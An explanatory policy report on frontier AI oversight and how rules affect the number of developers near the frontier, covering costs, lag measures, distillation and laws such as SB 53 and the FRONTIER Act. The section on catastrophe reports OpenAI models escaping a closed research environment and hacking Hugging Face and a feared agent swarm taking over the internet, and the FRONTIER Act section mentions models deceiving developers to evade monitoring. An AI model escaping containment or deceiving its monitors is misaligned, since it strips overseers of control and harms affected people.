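# Frontier AI Oversight and the Number of Developers Near the Frontier

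## What do oversight and the number of developers have to do with each other?

Frontier AI oversight is the body of rules, inspections and penalties that governments and other outside bodies apply to organisations training the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Its main purpose is to lower the chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. But oversight can also change how many organisations are able to train these systems, and that number may itself affect the danger. A rule that makes every developer more careful could still raise the overall risk, or lower it more than the rule's drafters planned, depending on how it changes the number of developers.

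Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations that train models at or close to the highest capability reached so far. A near-frontier developer is one whose best model trails the leading model by no more than a stated number of months, called the lag. The developer count, N, includes both groups and means little unless the lag is given. For example, an organisation eight months behind the leader counts towards N at a lag of twelve months but not at a lag of six.

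### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training software adjusts until the outputs are good. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development in stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns general patterns. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers combine the result with filters, web access and a chat interface, release it, and continue to monitor and update it.

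Developers release models in two main ways. Most leading companies keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) on their own servers and sell access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. This helps organisations with little money, but the developer can never recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and staying in front costs even more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power ("compute") for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. Budgets have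 since grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, both to train models and to run them for customers, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front.

Skilled people are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that when Meta shifted sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay.

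An entrant does not need all the cash up front. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion of debt for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). For most of that debt, Broadcom or Google, which both profit from the deployment, promised to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. So part of the barrier is getting credit, which requires an entrant to persuade investors, and probably a richer company, that it will be able to pay later.

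Followers may also need less compute than leaders, because they can learn from published work or train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). If so, they should need fewer experiments, and final training runs should make up a larger share of their research compute. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two smaller Chinese companies and found that the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They called the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and the error bars were wide. Since distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, it can help more developers get near the frontier but cannot by itself put any of them in the lead.

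### What makes a rule strict

Stringency here means how much a rule requires, how many developers it covers, and how reliably it is enforced. This division fits an early white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposed safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply.

Oversight can place light or heavy demands on developers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that, as a minimum, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine them, base release decisions on the risks they find, and keep monitoring the models after release. They also thought stricter standards would likely become appropriate, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations. Avoiding such jumps is close to what people now call pacing, which means deliberately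 slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

A rule usually applies only above a threshold of training compute, revenue or spending. In a tiered rule, duties increase with the developer's size or its models' capability. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, summarising the white paper, expected their approach to apply to only a "handful of well-resourced companies" and to place few or no burdens on other developers.

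To enforce rules, a regulator first needs information about what developers are doing, which it can get through reporting duties and whistleblower protections. The options after that range from voluntary certification, to an authority that can impose penalties, to a licence that a developer needs to release a model or perhaps even to train it. An independent verifier from outside the developer can do some of the checking, by auditing the developer's safety practices or judging whether they are adequate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), promising outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

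It helps to consider the three parts separately because they can affect N in different ways, and two rules that both seem tough could leave very different numbers of developers. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, meaning that it does not shrink when the developer is smaller, so a demanding test that applies to everyone burdens small developers most. If the same test applies only above a threshold that only the largest developers cross, small developers avoid that cost. If enforcement stops at a border, development may move across it, an effect known as leakage.

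### What counts as a catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Their scale counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or unquantifiable damage at the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. These thresholds are not obviously equivalent, as the researchers conceded. A cyberattack, for example, might cost $100 billion and kill nobody. The scale is still a useful minimum for what counts as catastrophic, and three kinds of event above it matter most here.

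The first is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of line with its makers' intentions, might be able to take over the entire internet.

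Mass-casualty misuse can happen without such a failure. Someone tries to kill many people with a biological weapon, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, and the model helps as asked. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

The remaining kind is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses AI to take and keep control of a state or something larger. The group might include a developer's leadership, government officials, or both. The AI system could work exactly as the group intends. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western efforts to build human-level AI, includes a less visible variant in which insiders secretly make a widely used system loyal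 to themselves.

### How one affects the other

Suppose a government requires three months of outside testing before any developer with a large enough training budget may release a model. The most obvious effect is to make each developer less risky. Testers find faults and developers fix some of them, which lowers the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. The analysis also has to include the number of developers, because that number can change and can matter.

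But the rule may also change N. A developer with thin funding might give up because it cannot afford three months without a new product, which would lower N. N could also rise if the leader waits for its testers while a rival below the threshold, or in another country, does not. If the rival trailed by five months before, its released model might now trail by only two, so it would be newly counted in N at a lag of three months. Knowing that a rule is strict is not enough to tell which effect will dominate.

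The number of developers near the frontier also changes for reasons unrelated to regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that if costs keep rising towards hundreds of billions of dollars, that alone will leave very few developers training frontier models. It also proposes a public-private project led by the United States and its allies, and acknowledges that this would concentrate training further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. So if the number of developers falls in the year after a law takes effect, the law may have had little to do with it.

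The number of developers affects risk in several ways, including by changing how each developer behaves. Racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, than one would without rivals, and having more rivals close behind may make it worse. But more rivals may also improve developers' behaviour. Forethought's researchers point out that competitors have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. The net effect of these pressures is partly an empirical question.

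Apart from any effect on how developers behave, having more of them can mean more separate chances for something to go wrong. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that even if many actors are careful enough, some plausibly won't be, and those who spend less on safety may increase their systems' capabilities faster. The least careful developer could then end up near the front. How much risk each extra developer adds depends on how alike the developers are. Carlsmith notes that different developers' systems can share safety-relevant properties even if the developers don't coordinate. If they all use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, cutting ten developers to three removes little of the danger. More developers can also make theft more likely, because each has its own defences that a spy might get through, although Forethought's researchers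 suspect that a single merged project would attract more serious attacks.

The number of developers also affects how power is distributed. When several developers are at a similar level, none has sole use of the best systems, and each has staff who could recognise and expose wrongdoing by another. Competition for customers gives more people access to advanced AI, which makes it harder for one person or group to seize power but may help someone who wants to cause mass casualties. More developers can therefore reduce one risk while increasing the other, which is a good reason not to combine the two into a single measure of catastrophe too early.

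Finally, oversight helps to set the number of developers, but that number also affects which oversight a government can put in place and enforce. A regulator can inspect three companies more closely than thirty, and three can more easily agree on a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer. But a government may find it hard to punish three companies it has come to depend on, and its officials have fewer independent experts to ask whether those companies are telling the truth.

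### Three worries that pull apart

People who agree that frontier AI is dangerous can disagree sharply about which of these effects to fear most, and therefore about how a good rule would change the number of developers near the frontier.

Some people fear that many developers will race each other. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. On this view, the problem is competition more than any one company, so good intentions at a single company will not do much to solve it.

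Others fear that having few developers would concentrate power. Forethought's researchers guess that merging all Western projects into one would probably do net harm for this reason, though they call their conclusion very uncertain. Going from several projects to one is also a more drastic step than going from ten to five. A person can fear both competition and concentrated power. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed placed both competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks of the next five years.

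The third worry is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of this, saying it uses fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Kahn reports that Sacks considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. He added that the need for compute tends to concentrate economic power anyway.

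Suspicion also comes from people who do not oppose regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. By mid-July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for frontier regulation, both in writing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Readers who fear racing may take these calls as a sign that the companies cannot stop by themselves, while those who distrust incumbents will want to know why the leaders are so keen on regulation. The 2023 white paper raised the same difficulty because its co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards those companies'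 interests, and called the suspicion healthy.

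## How many developers are near the frontier, and what sets the number?

In late 2026, the number of developers near the frontier could be four, six or twelve, depending on how one counts. Benchmark scores show who has built a strong model, training compute shows who has carried out a very large training run, and spending shows who can pay for the next one. Some developers rank high on one measure and do not appear on another.

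### Counting by lag

A model's lag is the time since the leading model of the day first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

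OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic and Moonshot on another Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If the same order holds on Raschka's index, N was at least four at a lag of 90 days (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) and at least six at 180 days, with Moonshot and Amazon added. The newsletter Interconnects, in its review of 2025, also counted four substantive providers of closed models, meaning models whose weights the developer does not release.

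These counts can change with the date on which they are taken. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind, so a 90-day cutoff would have included Moonshot for most of that month. By December it would have excluded Moonshot, because more time had passed. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

N also depends on which skill is tested. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. So if N counts developers within six months of the frontier, it may have included no open-weight developer on cybersecurity.

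Government testers have found a somewhat different pattern. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models lagged the frontier on cybersecurity by four to seven months, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. One of the two was GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it similar overall to an OpenAI model from December 2025, but similar on cybersecurity to an Anthropic model from February 2026. That would make cybersecurity one of its stronger areas.

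Benchmarks may also understate how far followers are behind the frontier. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's previous model probably did better on tests than in practical use, and guessed that it was about six months behind. Raschka's figure for the same model at release was 95 days.

### Counting by compute and by money

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Epoch AI identified 33 public models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Twelve developers made them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, Mistral, ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two developers have a model whose training compute is estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI with Grok-3 and, more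 speculatively, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google may also have trained models above that level, since Epoch AI could not estimate the compute for several of theirs.

The list stops in mid-2025, so both counts are minimums. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The estimates are also imprecise. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models had crossed the compute threshold.

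A bigger problem is that a fixed threshold is a poor guide to who is near the frontier now. A developer that has crossed 10^25 stays on the list, however far behind it has since fallen. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is on the list, even though DeepSeek's R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out, by Raschka's measure.

A third way to list the developers near the frontier is by spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic now spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, and that this spending is growing about fourfold annually, compared with threefold at OpenAI. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would together invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That averages roughly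 $150 billion per American company and $25 billion per Chinese company.

A cut-off at Anthropic's level would therefore probably include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might also qualify. The comparison is rough because the big cloud companies build many data centres to rent to others, including rival developers.

| Measure | Cut-off | Count | Developers |
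|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on general benchmarks, late 2026 | 90 days | at least 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Lag on general benchmarks, late 2026 | 180 days | at least 6 | the four above, Moonshot, Amazon |
| Training compute, to mid-2025 | 10^25 FLOP | at least 12 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, Mistral, ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei, Aramco |
| Training compute, to mid-2025 | 10^26 FLOP | at least 2 | xAI, Anthropic |
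| Spending, 2026 | about $40 billion a year | about 6 or 7 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, perhaps SpaceX |

Lag is usually the most useful of these measures for questions about risk, because it tracks what a developer's models can do. Spending is a better guide to who could still be near the frontier in two years.

### What keeps the number down

Even without the cost of complying with safety rules, few organisations could afford to train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released only two years after GPT-4, took about 22 times as much compute to train. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions.

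Money buys less of a lead than these figures suggest, though, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, found that 16 times as much training compute would by itself give a developer a lead of about 13 months. A developer with much less money can therefore stay within a year or so of the leader, but would struggle to overtake it.

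The leaders also benefit from economies of scale and scope. After paying to train a model, a developer can serve another customer for little more than the cost of running it, so a company with many customers can spread the cost of training across them. And since one general model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, the same training run earns money in many markets.

Followers have struggled to earn this income. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Popularity does not guarantee revenue. Eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights, but closed providers had taken 96% of the model revenue there in mid-2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

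Chips are also scarce, especially in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the country's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) projects that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028. China cannot easily make up the difference with domestic chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

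Much of this scarcity comes from US export controls, which are government policy but not a safety rule. Chinese developers have got around them partly by renting chips abroad. Rented clusters make up about a third of the compute that China can use for frontier training, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. In November 2026 the US began requiring a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth, though how firmly it will enforce this is unclear.

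Large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have chip stockpiles and other income. Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai are unprofitable and need to release new models regularly to raise money, so a long delay could put them out of business, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If the controls hold, they could reduce the number of developers within six months or a year of the frontier without affecting the four at the front.

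Skilled staff are a weaker constraint for China than chips, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees there. But a Shanghai investor told the Hindustan Times that talent might follow the computing power, and engineers without chips might change jobs or leave the country.

Finally, a developer can speed up its research by using its best model for code and experiments months before anyone outside has access. It can then use the results to build a better model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. If the effect is large, a short lead could grow. The effect weakens once the model goes on sale, because rivals can then use it for their own research, so it depends heavily on how long developers keep their best models to themselves.

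### What pushes the number up

Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the cost of any given capability. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. These improvements make it much easier to build a model as good as last year's best, but they don't automatically bring followers closer to the leader, who can use them to go further. For N to rise at a fixed lag, followers must get something more cheaply than the leader did.

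Leading developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of compute because the model learns little from most attempts. A follower can skip much of this trial and error through distillation, which means training its model on answers from the leader's model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

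Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates that without distillation the Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, and at thirteen to fourteen if Chinese developers could not follow American ones at all. The higher estimate also excludes other kinds of help, such as copying proven methods, buying the same training tasks and stealing secrets. The two estimates broadly agree, but both are guesses about conditions nobody has observed. If they are about right, doubling Moonshot's 93-day lag would bring it to 186 days, just outside N with a 180-day cutoff.

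American developers are now trying to cut off this help. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though the reduction may not last. Together with the chip rules, these efforts could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months, according to Tom's Hardware. They would also affect how quickly followers catch up if the leaders ever slow down. To assess that, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) suggests separating what Chinese developers can do with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the US.

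Published methods and open weights help entrants too. A start-up can study a strong open model's design, reuse its code or train it further instead of starting from scratch. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Arcee AI, a little-known American start-up, began releasing open-weight models with 400 billion parameters in January 2026. Arcee is a real entrant, but its releases are not evidence of entry near the frontier.

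Downloading Kimi also does not make someone a near-frontier developer, because they may not be able to train the next model. Many could not even run it, since the suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips. Open weights can therefore greatly increase the number of people with access to dangerous capabilities without changing N.

### Could the market tip to one developer?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argued that competition among the leading developers was fierce but might not last. They worried that the market could tip from several serious competitors to one dominant firm. If one developer's model becomes slightly better, it attracts more customers, whose payments fund a larger training run and whose use of the product shows what to improve. The next model is then further ahead and attracts still more customers. AI that helps with AI research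 could strengthen this loop, and rising training costs would make it harder for new competitors to enter.

The market has not tipped toward one developer in capability so far. At least four developers are within about three months of each other. Open-weight developers have not steadily fallen behind either. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, though other models in between had longer lags. Revenue from customers has not produced the runaway lead described in the argument, probably in part because rivals can learn from a model as soon as it is on sale.

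Revenue fits the argument better. Followers have found many users but little income, and income pays for the next training run. The research loop has also had little time to work, since AI systems have only recently become good enough to do much of the research. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, chip controls and defences against distillation could explain it, so that alone will not show that the market is tipping. One of the four American leaders pulling steadily away from the others would be clearer evidence, because all four have similar access to chips.

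### Does difficulty keep the field small?

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most things a person can. They modelled the race to build it as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Weak teams stay out because they would probably spend money and win nothing. They concluded that, because AGI is hard to build, the number of competing teams is unlikely ever to be very large.

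A standard contest formula shows why. Suppose the prize is worth R, and each team's effective effort is its spending multiplied by its productivity, a. A team's chance of winning is its effective effort divided by the sum of b and all teams' effective effort, where b is the task's difficulty. When b is large, it is quite likely that nobody wins. A team gains from entering only if R × a is greater than b plus its rivals' total effective effort.

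Suppose the prize is worth 100 and two teams, each with a productivity of 1, are already competing. If b, the difficulty of the task, is 10, each team spends about 24, and a third should enter only if it is at least 59% as productive as they are. If b is 40, the two teams spend less, about 18 each, but the third must be at least 76% as productive. A harder task therefore keeps out some teams that would have competed on an easier one.

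The small number of developers near the frontier fits this prediction, and so does the entry of Amazon, which is far richer than most possible entrants. But the small number is weak evidence for the model, because expensive chips or tipping would also produce it.

Two of its assumptions also look wrong for followers. It assumes that the winner takes everything, but developers well behind the leader can still attract customers and investors. Moonshot told investors after Kimi K3's success that it planned to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Naudé and Dimitri did consider an intermediate prize for useful AI short of AGI, which is closer to what has happened. Their model also assumes that rivals' spending only makes winning harder, but in practice the leaders' spending also produces models for followers to copy. The model therefore explains the four developers at the front better than it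 explains the larger group a few months behind them.

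## What do current and proposed rules require, and of whom?

Most rules for frontier AI place their heaviest duties on the few developers at the frontier, while many developers a few months behind have lighter duties or none. The requirements range from publishing a safety plan to never building certain systems. As of December 2026, the only frontier safety statutes in the United States are state laws that mainly require disclosure. The European Union requires more, and most rules stricter than the EU's exist only as bills or essays.

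### Disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the authorities about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers.

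Under SB 53, developers write these plans themselves. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its plan, but not for writing a weak one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic currently spends on compute and infrastructure in 13 minutes. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on what journalists, researchers, customers and legislators do with the information developers publish.

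New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same two thresholds, but it is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Illinois has passed a related law, SB 315. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass all three laws.

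A Utah bill with similar thresholds cleared a state House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The main federal attempts to override these laws have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). None is a statute, so developers still have to obey SB 53.

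### Managing risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act lets a regulator judge whether the developer has done enough, unlike a pure disclosure law. Developers can show that they comply by following a July 2025 code of practice, which generally expects them to bring in outside evaluators.

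These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

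The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, far more than California's penalties. The Act also covers more developers, because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The 10^25 threshold could therefore cover all twelve developers on Epoch AI's list.

### Independent audit

Under a disclosure law, there may be nobody outside the company to check whether it is following its plan. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address this problem. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. Neither bill originally required frontier developers to hire an auditor.

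The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It came out of a 269-page discussion draft, which the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would sort developers into three tiers, and those in a higher tier would also have to meet the duties of the tiers below.

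The lowest tier covers every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a report by the time they release each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

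The middle tier is for developers that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to register with the government, publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and regularly report risks from their internal use of models. Each year they would also have to hire an outside auditor to check whether they had followed the framework.

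The top tier covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. These developers would also need a federally licensed independent verifier. The verifier would assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor checks whether the developer kept to its framework. The verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

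The verifier could not block a release. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the problems, and the verifier would then judge whether that was adequate. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file the required responses, but none for receiving a bad opinion. Pressure on developers would come mainly from publicity, since they must publish a redacted version of each report, and from the government's emergency powers. Each developer would choose its own verifier, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes in a supportive analysis. The bill bans conflicts of interest, but a verifier may still be reluctant to upset a client it wants to keep.

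The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a debatable standard. A model with expected benefits worth $1 trillion and a 1% chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe could pass, because its expected loss is $500 billion. Many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable whatever the benefits.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the million deaths on the scale Saeri and colleagues used. But the incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company's leaders could use an obedient AI system to seize power without meeting this definition.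 The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It therefore does more to address fears of accidents and misuse than fears of concentrated power.

The top tier's two financial tests seem to separate the leaders from most of their followers. Of the six developers within 180 days of the frontier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon probably pass both, and Moonshot probably does not. A developer has to meet both tests, so one that spent $15 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. If it used its models only internally, it would not have to publish reports on them. A secretive company with patient investors could therefore reach the frontier with little scrutiny under the bill.

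Under the FRONTIER Act, top-tier developers would have at least a year to hire a verifier after the government first licensed one that could take on a client. The Commerce Department would have only 180 days to write the main regulations and set up reporting systems. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for making little provision for the office responsible for this work.

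The bill's effect on state law is also changing. The original text would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It was aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would not override state laws that are more protective, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

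### The power to stop a release

Governments can control releases with a veto, which lets developers release a model unless officials object, or a licence, which makes them wait for permission. A slow regulator therefore lets models through under a veto but delays them under a licence. Neither the US nor the EU currently requires a licence to train or release a frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new evidence. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. This power would apply to all three tiers, so it is the only strong measure in the bill that could affect a small developer.

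In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That same month, the administration used export controls against model releases. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, both abroad and among foreign nationals in the United States. They do not depend on a company's revenue or a model's training compute, and courts have limited power to review them. An administration can therefore act quickly, but it can also favour one company over another.

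The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a foreign military, would still be possible. People who fear abuse of government power may welcome this limit, but those who expect danger to arrive without much warning may worry that the government would have to wait until it was imminent.

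In his June essay, Amodei proposed a broader veto, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a government agency or an authorised private organisation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could then block a model whose risks were unacceptable. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism.

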